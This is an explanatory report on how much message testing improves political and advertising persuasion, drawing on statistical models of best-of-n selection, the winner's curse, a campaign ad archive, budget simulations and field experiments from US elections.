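# How much message testing and optimization improve political and advertising persuasion

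## How message testing works and what limits its gains

Message testing means showing randomly chosen people different versions of a message, or none, to learn which version persuades them most. Political campaigns test advertisements this way before they buy airtime. Companies test web pages, headlines and emails, and AI developers use similar measurements to train language models that write ads or argue with people. The practical question for all of them is how much more convincing the best of, say, a hundred versions is than an ordinary one.

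### The steps of a test

A test starts with a set of candidate messages, say five short videos in favour of the same ballot measure. The tester recruits people and randomly assigns each of them to watch one of the videos or to join a control group, which sees nothing or something unrelated. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, prior opinion and everything else, so any difference between their answers comes either from the videos or from chance. Everyone then says whether they support the measure. If 52 percent of the control group support it and 54 percent of those who saw the third video do, the third video has an estimated persuasive effect of 2 percentage points. The tester picks the video with the highest estimate and spends the advertising budget on it. Statisticians and AI researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of candidates.

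Many commercial tests have no control group. An A/B test compares two or more versions with each other, usually on the live users of a website, so it can show that version B beats version A but not whether either one works. Version A is often whatever the company already uses. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this a champion-challenger test, and they point out that when earlier testing has already improved the champion, which is the existing version, most challengers will probably offer no further improvement.

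In a survey experiment, recruited people see a message and answer questions soon afterwards. This is quick and fairly cheap, but participants pay more attention than someone half-watching television, and an opinion given a minute later may not carry through to a vote. A field experiment randomizes which messages people see in an ordinary setting and records votes, purchases or answers to a later survey. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, expect ads to have much smaller effects in the field than in surveys. If every effect is a tenth as large, the tester needs a hundred times as many people to tell the messages apart equally well, which is a large part of why campaigns choose their ads with surveys.

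For decades, campaigns relied on focus groups and consultants' intuition, and many still do. In December 2007, Barack Obama's presidential campaign ran an early and often retold online test, trying 24 versions of its sign-up page on 310,382 visitors. The versions combined four buttons with six images or videos. Siroker (2010), in *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment*, recalls that the staff strongly favoured one of the videos, but every video did worse than every image. By the 2022 midterms, one testing company, Swayable, had tested ads for the Democratic side in 20 of the 36 House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups, according to Hewitt and colleagues.

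The Obama test also shows how the same result can look large or small depending on how it is measured. On the original page, 8.26 percent of visitors signed up, compared with 11.6 percent on the best version, a gain of 3.3 percentage points, or 40.6 percent in relative terms. The relative figure is more useful to a campaign manager, because the same traffic now brings in 40 percent more names. The percentage-point gain better shows how much a well-chosen message influences readers, since it means that about three in every hundred visitors did something they would not otherwise have done. In persuasion studies, the average effect is often a point or two, so even a 50 percent relative improvement adds at most a point.

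### The expected effect of the winner

Suppose the true effects of all the messages a team might write follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. An untested message achieves μ on average, and about two thirds of messages have true effects within τ of μ. A test only estimates these effects, and each estimate has a random sampling error with standard deviation s, which shrinks as more people take part.

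Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, worked out what to expect from the option that measures best in this situation. They had job interviews and mate selection in mind, but the algebra carries over:

expected true effect of the winner = μ + τ × [τ / √(τ² + s²)] × E(n)

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page with code, compares ways of computing it. Its value is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of five messages is therefore on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying by τ converts this to percentage points. The fraction in square brackets accounts for how much measurement noise reduces the gain. It equals 1 when measurement is perfect, about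 0.71 when the noise is as large as the true spread, and close to 0 when the noise is much larger.

True differences and sampling errors are independent, so their variances add, and the estimates have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²). The top estimate is therefore, on average, √(τ² + s²) × E(n) above μ. Only a fraction τ² / (τ² + s²) of that distance reflects a better message, and the rest is sampling error. Multiplying the distance by this fraction gives the formula.

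This example assumes an average effect of 1 point and a spread of 0.5, a ratio close to the one Hewitt and colleagues measured among real campaign ads. The last two columns of the table also assume a sampling error of 1 point.

| Messages tested | Winner's true effect, perfect measurement | Winner's true effect, s = 1 | Winner's apparent effect, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 2.30 |
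| 10 | 1.77 | 1.34 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 1.56 | 3.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.62 | 1.72 | 4.62 |

If tests measured persuasion perfectly, the best of a hundred versions would be more than twice as persuasive as an ordinary one, a gain of 1.25 points. Measurement noise reduces that gain to about half a point.

Even an error of 1 point requires a large test. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, each message needs about 2,500 people to keep the error in its group's average that low, so testing a hundred messages would take about 250,000 people. Error in the control group raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it does not change which message wins.

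### Why the winner's score is too high

The last column of the table shows the effect a tester would observe for the winning message, which is well above the true effect. The winner among five messages appears to have an effect of about 2.3 points when its true effect is 1.26. This happens even in a properly run test, because the top scorer is usually a message that is somewhat better than average and was also, by chance, shown to a more receptive sample, an advantage it won't have when the campaign airs the ad.

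*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for decisions in general. In its example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

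Berman and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people tend to confuse. The first is the difference between the winner's score and the winner's own true effect. The second is the difference between the winner's score and the true effect of the best message. The third, regret, is the amount lost by running the winner instead of the best message, and it equals the first quantity minus the second. In the five-message example, the three quantities average 1.04, 0.72 and 0.32 points.

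Regret depends only on which message the tester picks, and raw scores work well for making that choice. The forecast of the chosen message's performance needs correcting, but in simulations by Berman and colleagues, no single correction did best everywhere. The uncorrected score was a good forecast when the versions differed a lot. When they were nearly alike, it was better to use cross-fitting, in which the tester chooses the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another. Corrections also make estimates less precise, sometimes so much that the tester can no longer say with confidence that the challenger beats the champion.

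Companies that test constantly face this problem repeatedly. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that experiments chosen for launch often have inflated effect estimates, particularly when the tests were too small. It proposes shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward what past experiments would predict, with a stronger pull on noisy estimates. Errors can also accumulate over repeated rounds. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that optimizes prompts, the instructions given to a language model, by promoting the best-scoring variant in each cycle of live tests. Chaining the winners' measured gains gave a cumulative improvement of 29.4 percent, which the paper describes as optimistically biased because every cycle counted the winner's luck as progress and the noise was larger than the true differences between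 variants.

Luck explains little of the Obama page's 3.3-point gain. Each version had roughly 13,000 visitors, which puts the sampling error near a quarter of a point. If all 24 versions had been equally good, the luckiest would have come out about half a point above the average. The famous estimate that the page raised an extra $60 million is less reliable. Siroker, who was selling testing software when he made the estimate, credited the winning page with 2.88 million of the campaign's eventual ten million sign-ups and multiplied that by the average donation of $21. This assumes that the measured gain lasted for the rest of the campaign, and that people who signed up only because of a better button gave as much as everyone else.

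### What holds the gain down

Each additional message tested adds less to the expected gain. Testing 1,000 messages instead of 5 takes 200 times as much work but, with perfect measurement, raises the gain over an average message only from 0.58 points to 1.62. E(n) cannot exceed √(2 ln n), which grows extremely slowly. E(n) is only about 6.4 for ten billion draws, so the best of ten billion messages in the example would have an effect of 4.2 points, if testing could identify it. Skufca and ben-Avraham make a similar point about costs. If it is worth examining 10 options at a given price per option, cutting that price to a tenth makes it worth examining about 70, which raises E(n) from 1.54 to 2.38. Language models have made drafts nearly free, but testing each one still takes a few thousand subjects.

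This result assumes that message effects follow a bell curve. If effects were heavy-tailed, with a few messages working far better than the rest, a long search would be worthwhile. Skufca and ben-Avraham show that under a power law, the expected maximum grows in proportion to n raised to the power 1/α, where n is the number of messages tested and α describes how quickly extreme values become rare. With α = 2, testing a hundred times as many messages makes the best one ten times as strong, on average. Persuasion cannot follow a power law without limit, since no message can win over more than 100 percent of its audience, but it might over the range that testers explore. Large archives of website tests are a good place to look for this pattern.

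The formula also describes a single round of testing, with every candidate drawn from the same pool. A writer who studies the winners and then writes a better second batch raises μ, and the formula can't be used to predict how far μ can rise.

The pool of test subjects is usually fixed, so testing more messages leaves fewer people for each and makes the estimates noisier. Suppose the tester in the example has 12,500 people. Dividing them among 5 messages gives an expected gain of 0.26 points over an untested message, and dividing them among 10 gives almost the same. Dividing them among 100, with 125 people each, gives only 0.14, because the estimates are so noisy that the choice is not far from random. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) derives the general result that the true value of the options a company selects rises as its estimates get less noisy. For cases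 where each extra candidate has a fixed cost, Skufca and ben-Avraham show that if testing two options yields a net gain, testing three yields a larger one, because E(3) is exactly one and a half times E(2).

A test that measures clicks or opinions stated in a survey is using a proxy for the votes or sales that the persuader wants. If messages' true effects on the proxy and on the real goal correlate at r, where 1 is perfect agreement, the expected gain on the goal is multiplied by r, in addition to the reduction from noise. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the gain. Finding the very best message by proxy is harder still. In simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, two measures had to correlate at about 0.91 for the top scorer among 100 on one to have an even chance of being the top scorer on the other. The proxy's winner will still usually be above average on the goal.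 *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) offers some reassurance about surveys. It compared results within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

The spread of true effects probably matters most, because τ enters the formula twice, as a multiplier and inside the noise penalty. Halving it in the example, from 0.5 to 0.25, cuts the gain from testing a hundred messages with an error of 1 point from 0.56 to 0.15. When options hardly differ, Skufca and ben-Avraham advise picking one without measuring. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens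 of times more persuasive than average ones. Among the campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, τ was about half of μ, a wide spread in relative terms but at most 1.5 points in absolute terms.

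## Campaigns' own tests of 617 political ads

For a long time, outsiders could not measure how much campaign ads differ in their true effects, because campaigns usually keep their results private and researchers who obtain some have reason to publish only the surprising ones. Swayable, the testing company that worked in many close House races in 2022, avoided both problems by giving Hewitt and colleagues the data from every test of a candidate video it had run in the 2018 and 2020 American elections. The data cover 146 survey experiments on 617 ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. The 51 campaigns that had paid for the tests were all Democratic or left-leaning. None of them could hold back an embarrassing result, so the archive is free of publication bias.

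### How far the ads differed

A campaign uploaded several videos and named the states whose voters it wanted to reach. Swayable recruited people online and randomly assigned each of them to watch one of the ads or a placebo, which was a public service announcement on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for the candidate and how favourably they felt about the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues converted these ratings to a 0–100 scale, so a "point" in their results is a hundredth of the scale, which is not quite the same as one voter in a hundred. Sorting respondents into supporters and opponents instead changed the average effect in the 2020 races below the presidency only slightly, from 1.2 points to 1.5.

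Hewitt and colleagues used a random-effects meta-analysis to separate real differences between ads from sampling error. This method estimates how much variation sampling error alone would produce and attributes the rest to the ads. The table gives their results for vote choice, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. "Downballot" means every office below president.

| Election | Average effect (μ) | Spread of true effects (τ) | τ/μ |
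|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.27 (1.60 to 2.94) | 1.42 (0.90 to 1.99) | 0.63 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.18 (0.86 to 1.51) | 0.47 (0.00 to 0.85) | 0.40 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.85 (0.69 to 1.00) | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.50) | 0.40 |

The article's text rounds the 2018 spread to 1.5 points, but the later *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects this to 1.4.

The ratio in the last column shows how much ads' effects vary relative to the average effect. It was somewhat higher for favourability than for vote choice, and Hewitt and colleagues put the overall average at 0.51. If effects follow a bell curve, about one ad in six is at least 51 percent more persuasive than the average ad, and another one in six at least 51 percent less. In absolute terms the difference is tiny. In the presidential race, an ad one standard deviation above the average raised support by about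 1.2 points instead of 0.85. Under the same assumption, only about one ad in forty had a true effect above 5.1 points in 2018, or above 1.5 points in the 2020 presidential race.

The interval for the 2020 downballot spread includes zero, so the vote-choice data cannot quite rule out that all those ads were equally effective, although they clearly differed in their effects on favourability. The 2018 surveys allowed "no opinion" answers, which the placebo group gave more often and the analysis excluded. Hewitt and colleagues think this shifts the estimates for all the ads in an experiment up or down together, which would make the 2018 averages less trustworthy than the spread.

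A campaign chooses among its own ads, so the most relevant spread is among ads in the same experiment. That spread was a little smaller, at 1.26, 0.37 and 0.33 points for the three sets of races. Dividing by the average effects gives ratios of about 0.56, 0.31 and 0.39, which suggests that 0.51 is slightly too high for a single campaign's ads.

### An earlier study that found ads much alike

Four years earlier, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. They tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people, and concluded that effectiveness does not vary greatly from ad to ad or from person to person. Alexander Coppock co-wrote both papers.

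Their experiments ran in 29 separate weeks between March and election day. Each week, the polling company YouGov supplied a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, and the researchers picked ads that were then on the air or in the news. Respondents saw either a campaign ad (two in some weeks) or an ad for car insurance. On average, a campaign ad moved vote choice by 0.7 points in the intended direction, with a standard error just as large, so the true effect could be zero. Favourability moved by 0.05 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant change. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups worked about as well as the candidates' own. The effects also did not differ reliably by viewers' party or by whether they lived in a battleground state.

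The two studies found similar average effects, 0.7 points in the 2016 presidential race and 0.85 in the 2020 race. They appear to conflict on the spread of effects across ads, but the 2016 experiments were too small to settle much about it. A weekly sample of 1,000 split four ways leaves about 250 people per group, and the difference between two such groups has a sampling error of more than 4 points before any statistical adjustment. A true spread of a third of a point would be too small to detect. Coppock and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all the ads had the same effect on vote choice (p = 0.07), but they explicitly declined to affirm it. Their best estimate of the spread was 2 points, which is larger than any in the Swayable archive. Their data do rule out the possibility that the small average hid a set of ads with very large effects.

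The article misprinted the p-value for a test of whether the 2016 effects on vote choice differed across ads and types of viewer. It reported 0.96, which would suggest almost no variation. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects this to 0.0961. The test still does not reject uniform effects at the usual 0.05 threshold, but it comes much closer than the article reported.

The two findings can both be true because effects are small for every kind of ad and audience examined, but some ads are still 50% more effective than others. The Swayable archive was large enough to reveal these differences, with about fifteen times as many respondents and twelve times as many ads as the other study.

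Coppock and colleagues also used their results to illustrate the effect of publication bias. If journals had printed only their statistically significant estimates, readers would have seen a handful of large effects, some in the wrong direction, and theorists would have tried to explain why those particular ads were so powerful in those particular weeks.

### Predicting the winner

Campaigns would not need to pay for testing if they could tell good ads from bad ones by looking at them. Hewitt and colleagues collected theories about what makes ads persuasive from the academic literature and from Swayable's clients, then had research assistants code each ad for its tone, messenger, emotional appeals, use of facts, production quality and many other features. Of 39 possible consistent relationships between a feature and persuasiveness, they found one. In both the downballot and the presidential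 races of 2020, "pushier" ads, which told viewers more bluntly what to think or do, improved favourability more. The pattern did not hold for vote choice. Pushiness was also among the features that the assistants agreed on least, with a reliability of only 0.22 for a single rater, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Several features mattered in some races but not in others, according to *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (Lempinen, 2024), a news release from the University of California, Berkeley. Ads that focused on issues did very well in the 2018 congressional races but had no such advantage in 2020. A female messenger helped in the contest between Trump and Biden but not in the downballot races held on the same day.

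Within a single election, the main features together explained 12 to 34 percent of the variation in effects on favourability and 0 to 39 percent for vote choice. Hewitt and colleagues consider this too little to be meaningful. That seems a bit harsh for the upper end of the range, but a campaign would learn which features worked only after testing, and the lesson would probably be out of date by the next election. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that voters' priorities shift and that each ad's effect depends on what the opponent has just said. The comparison is also only descriptive, since nobody assigned features to ads at random.

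Experienced professionals might still notice what a coding scheme misses. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested this with 172 short written messages on 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and cancelling student debt. They took the messages from sources like advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. They measured the messages' effects in a survey experiment with 23,167 people, who gave 67,215 answers in total. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked.

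Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public expected messages to have much larger effects than they do, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped, and 91 percent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, adds from an interview with David Broockman that the practitioners did not agree with one another, so they were not following a shared but mistaken conventional wisdom. Stafford guesses that campaign staff, who tend to be younger and far more political than swing voters, cannot discount their own reaction to an ad.

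This doesn't prove that professional judgement is worthless. First, the measured effects are noisy, because dividing 67,215 answers among 172 messages and a control group leaves fewer than 400 per message. Even someone who knew every true effect would have missed some of the measured winners. Second, somebody in politics had already thought each of the 172 messages worth using. The same is true of the 617 ads, since a campaign seldom produces a video that it expects to fail. Professionals may be quite good at rejecting terrible ideas, which neither study could detect, and still be unable to rank the ideas that remain.

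People forecast better in some other settings. *Forecasting Social Science*, which covers 53,298 predictions about 100 research projects, reports that forecasters overestimate effects but that their average forecast predicts the actual result quite well. Expertise in the field made no difference there either. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* found that both academics and practitioners forecast better than the public, and that practitioners were better than academics at identifying the best performers. Differences between whole interventions are probably larger and easier to predict than differences between two competent messages on the same subject, and averaging many people's guesses cancels out some of their individual errors. A campaign with five finished ads and a few consultants has neither advantage.

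### What a test is worth to a campaign

Testing ads leaves a campaign less money for airtime. To find the best balance between the two, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical competitive Senate campaign. They assumed that ordinary advertising gains one net vote per $200, an ad costs $15,000 to produce, and each survey respondent costs $2.50. The $200 figure comes from earlier research on television advertising, and the other two come from practitioners.

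For a given budget, they considered many combinations of how many ads to produce and how many people to survey, and simulated 10,000 tests of each. Each simulation drew true effects for the ads and added the sampling error expected from a survey of that size. The simulated campaign then spent the rest of its budget airing the ad that appeared to perform best. The votes gained depended on that ad's true effect.

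The best share of the budget to spend on testing depended heavily on how much the ads' effects varied. It was zero when ads were practically identical (τ/μ of 0.01), 10 to 13 percent at the measured value of 0.51, and 13 to 17 percent at 1.01. For a campaign with $1 million, 12 percent would cover, for instance, five ads and 18,000 respondents.

A $1 million campaign that tested optimally gained 1,581 more votes than one that did not test, and a $5 million campaign gained 15,197 more. Without testing, these budgets buy about 5,000 and 25,000 votes, so testing increased the votes gained by roughly 32 and 61 percent, after paying for the tests. Because the campaigns that tested had less money left for airtime, the ads they chose must have been about 1.5 and 1.8 times as persuasive as an average ad.

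Lempinen quotes Broockman, one of the study's lead authors, as saying that ads developed with such tests can "easily double the effectiveness of their advertising spending". The simulation does not support "easily". With a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.51, a campaign would need to pick the best of about 25 ads, measured without error, to get one twice as persuasive as the average, and the cost of making 25 ads would reduce the gain. The claim is easier to defend if the comparison is with a poor ad instead of an average one. An ad one standard deviation above the mean is about three times as persuasive as one a standard deviation below it, and a campaign relying on intuition could well choose the weaker ad. But a campaign that chooses at random gets an average ad on average, so 32 or 61 percent is the fairer estimate of what testing adds.

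Half of the study's authors (James Slezak, Valerie Coffman, Nathaniel Lubin and Mohammad Hamidian) declare a financial interest in Swayable, which sells these tests and holds a patent on some of the study's methods. Luke Hewitt worked for the company for part of 2020, and he and Ben Tappin have founded an organization that does public opinion research. Swayable designed and ran the experiments, while Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and Tappin analysed the data independently under an agreement that let them publish any result. They registered their main analyses in advance and made the data public, and the recalculations in the errata changed no conclusion. These safeguards protect the measured effects fairly well. They do less for the simulation, because its results are attractive to anyone selling tests and depend on assumptions that can't be checked against the archive.

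### From the survey to the voting booth

The most important of these assumptions is that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and election day. If an ad is 50 percent more persuasive than average when people are surveyed right after watching it, the simulation treats it as 50 percent more persuasive than average on election day.

In the study's appendix, Hewitt and colleagues put the effect of an ad in the field at about 0.015 percentage points, or one vote for every 6,700 or so viewers. That is roughly a hundredth of its effect in a survey. They know of no study that has tested the assumption, because with effects this small, a field test would need about 25 million people per ad to tell ads apart as well as a survey does with 2,500.

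Ads' effects may not all shrink by the same proportion outside surveys. One ad might make a strong first impression that fades within days, while a duller one might teach viewers a fact they remember in November. Some ads could also make it easier for survey respondents to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. People at home can look away, so ads that hold attention would have an advantage there that they lack in a survey that makes everyone watch to the end. Differences between ads could therefore be larger on television than in surveys, but the ads that do best might not be the same.

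Coppock and colleagues showed seven of their ads in more than one week of the 2016 campaign and found that each worked about equally well whenever they tested it. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' tests of ads about policies and found that ads which did better the first time also tended to do better six months later. This suggests that the ad that tests best in September will probably still be a good one in October. But both studies compared survey results only with other survey results, so they don't show whether ads that do well in surveys also do well in a real campaign.

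Tappin and Hewitt (2024) dropped the assumption of proportional shrinkage in a similar analysis of public health campaigns, *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*. They included the correlation between messages' effects in surveys and in the field, which would be 1 under proportional shrinkage. Based on the handful of relevant studies, their best guess was 0.5, with a pessimistic value of 0.2 and an optimistic value of 0.8. Their best guess for τ/μ was 0.4.

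Applying their correlations to the Senate simulation, with test spending held at about 12 percent of the budget, changes the results considerably:

| Correlation between survey and field | Gain on $1 million | Gain on $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hewitt and colleagues' assumption) | 32% | 61% |
| 0.5 | about 10% | about 25% |
| 0.2 | about −3% | about 3% |

In the middle row, testing is still a good investment, though the gain is far less than a doubling. In the bottom row, the smaller campaign would do better spending the money on airtime. A campaign that knew the correlation was low would test less and so lose less, but it has no way of knowing the correlation.

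Tappin and Hewitt were moderately positive about message testing for vaccination campaigns on social media, where each message costs about $1,000 to make and each respondent costs $0.75. Testing probably pays for itself at the typical budget of $105,000, and it does so under a wide range of assumptions at budgets of about $210,000 or more.

### Testing and the influence of money

In both analyses, bigger campaigns gain more from testing, both in absolute terms and proportionally. A test costs the same for any campaign, but bigger campaigns can apply its result to more airtime. They can also afford to produce more ads to test and survey more people. In the Senate simulation, the best-funded campaigns paid about $50 less per vote than the smallest ones.

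Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections, which they call troubling for democracy. Their figures suggest roughly that, without testing, a campaign with five times its rival's budget wins five times as many votes through advertising, 25,000 against 5,000. If both test optimally, it wins about 40,200 against 6,600, or 6.1 times as many, and its lead grows from 20,000 votes to nearly 34,000. With a survey-to-field correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be about 5.7 and the lead just under 26,000, and either increase in the lead could decide a close race.

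Most of that lead comes from starting with five times the money. The simulation also models only one campaign at a time. If two opponents have equal budgets and both test, their gains largely cancel out, but either would fall behind by stopping. Something like this may already be happening in the most competitive races, at least on one side, since Swayable tested ads for Democrats in all eleven Senate races that forecasters rated as toss-ups in 2020 and 2022.

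## Advertising programmes measured in real elections

Field experiments on real campaigns show how much persuasion lasts until election day, despite weeks of news coverage and opposing advertising. Since professionals chose most of the messages and audiences, these experiments also give an idea of how much professional campaigns persuade voters.

### Forty-nine field experiments

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising by American campaigns with nine canvassing studies of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in a general election is zero. The table gives the average effects from the earlier studies, in percentage points.

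| Setting | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The estimate in the top row is equivalent to persuading about one person in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Including the new studies gave a similar result, with personal contact near election day having an average effect of 0.58 points (interval −0.50 to 1.66). There is much less evidence on advertising, with only two estimates each for television and online ads in the last two months before election day. An effect of 0.015 points, which Hewitt and colleagues assume for a single ad in the field,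 would be too small to detect in data like these.

Early contact often persuades voters temporarily. In late August 2016, canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. Television ads for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, lost their effect within a week. Kalla and Broockman call the early effects clearly positive, although the confidence interval in their table just includes zero. The interval excludes zero when they leave out one study that tested seven kinds of advertising.

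They attribute the pattern to party labels. By November, most voters have heard the arguments they care to remember, and they can tell from the party label on the ballot which candidate they will probably agree with. Ballot measures and primaries have no such label, which leaves more room for persuasion. The average effect in primaries is very uncertain, but poor canvassing can't easily explain the zero effects in general elections, because Working America, which did the canvassing in the new studies, gained about 11 points for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 mayoral primary.

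The other exception is that campaigns sometimes persuade voters in general elections when the opponent holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invests heavily in finding people who might switch. Working America ran experiments during the 2016 race, looked for the kinds of voters who had responded, and sent its canvassers to them. Kalla and Broockman think this probably worked, but the evidence is modest. Only one of four estimates was clearly positive (2.75 points on the presidential vote in Ohio), the average of the four was about 0.9 points with a slightly larger standard error, and the comparisons were not randomized. Kalla and Broockman also leave open the possibility that campaigns could find more persuasive messages.

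### An eight-month programme in 2020

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, by Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, measured the effect of an entire advertising programme. This addressed a pollster's objection that experiments often show people too little advertising to expect a change. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on digital ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states, and withheld the ads from a random group of voters. The ads reached about 60 percent of the people Acronym targeted, and each of those people received 754 ad impressions on average, at a cost of $4.46 per person.

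Acronym used statistical scores that predict each registered voter's behaviour to target people with mid-range scores for both supporting Trump and voting. From July it narrowed the audience to people who probably paid little attention to politics or had no degree. The 536 ads included ordinary campaign videos and "promoted news", which are paid posts linking to real news articles under the news outlet's own branding. Nearly all the ads after August were promoted news. Advertisers like this format because the message seems to come from a news organization rather than a campaign. The early ads mostly attacked Trump, and the later ones also praised Biden. The article does not describe Acronym testing the ads against each other, so the results apply to a large professional programme, but not necessarily to one built on message testing.

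The researchers compared turnout in the official voter records of 2 million people:

| Group | Effect on turnout, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Leaning to Biden | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Leaning to Trump | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The average effect is zero to within about a quarter of a point. The gap of 0.7 points between the two groups of leaners is statistically significant (p = 0.036), though its confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 1.4. Acronym would have wanted this pattern, with more of Biden's likely voters turning out and fewer of Trump's, but the evidence for it is not very strong. The drop among Trump leaners is no larger than its standard error. The researchers had also planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72 percent of them. They switched to the Trump support score after seeing data on early voting but before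 seeing final turnout.

Even if both effects are real, they were expensive. Acronym spent about $2.70 for each person it tried to reach, so a 0.4-point increase in turnout among Biden leaners, the group where the ads worked best, cost about $670 per additional voter. The ads may also have changed some people's choice of candidate, which voter records don't include. Because about 40 percent of the intended audience never received the ads, the effects on people who did were probably larger, perhaps by two thirds.

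### Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Meta, which owns both platforms, removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the six weeks before the 2020 election and replaced them with other ads. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the changes would involve ads. Meta could not block publication of the results.

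In the Facebook control group, the average user saw 23 political ads a week, though half of users saw about nine or fewer. Of the presidential ads, 46 percent were for fundraising and 26 percent were meant to persuade. Democrats and Republicans mainly saw ads from their own party. People who said they were undecided saw fewer political ads than those who had decided.

Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, opinions of Trump, turnout or vote choice. Many of the confidence intervals are narrow. They exclude changes in polarization larger than 0.043 standard deviations, about two years of growth at the pace since 1978, and changes in self-reported turnout larger than 0.69 percentage points.

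Another group of Facebook users lost only "list-targeted" ads, which advertisers aim at people on a list they upload, visitors to their own website, or users whom Facebook's algorithm considers similar. These made up 62 percent of all political ads in the control group and at least 73 percent of the presidential ones, so removing them is a reasonable test of whether data-driven targeting moves voters. The removal cut presidential ads from 4.7 a week to 0.55. Most outcomes did not change, but Trump gained 2.7 net votes per 100 people, counting a switch from Biden to Trump as two. Taken alone, that result is significant (p = 0.007) and would mean that targeted ads had been helping Biden. Allcott and colleagues attribute it to chance because it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes they examined. They are probably right, since removing all political ads, including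 the targeted ones, had no such effect, and opinions of Trump did not change.

The study is less conclusive about whether the ads were worth buying. Pro-Biden ads shown to Democrats and pro-Trump ads shown to Republicans could cancel out in the overall vote, so the researchers also estimated how much the ads helped each person's own party. These are the Facebook results with both parties pooled:

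| Effect of seeing the ads | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Net votes for own party's candidate, per 100 people | 2.0 | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| Turnout in official records, in points | −0.9 | −3.2 to 1.3 |
| Contributions per person | $0.96 | −$1.16 to $3.07 |
| Net votes per $1,000 of advertising | 14 | −1 to 30 |

An effect of two net votes per 100 people would be large for six weeks of advertising, but the study could not rule out an effect twice as large or no effect at all. Earlier research cited by Allcott and colleagues estimates that television advertising yields about six votes per $1,000, which is well inside the study's interval. Donations alone could have covered the cost of the study's ads. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers say the ads had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes but may still have been worthwhile because they were so cheap.

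The results might also differ in another race, since the six weeks before a bitterly contested presidential election are probably the hardest time to change anyone's mind. The participants had all volunteered, so the results might differ among other people too.

### What a null result implies about testing

These experiments compare running an advertising programme with running none. The benefit of message testing is the difference in effect between a programme's best ads and its average ads, and none of these experiments randomized which of the two ran.

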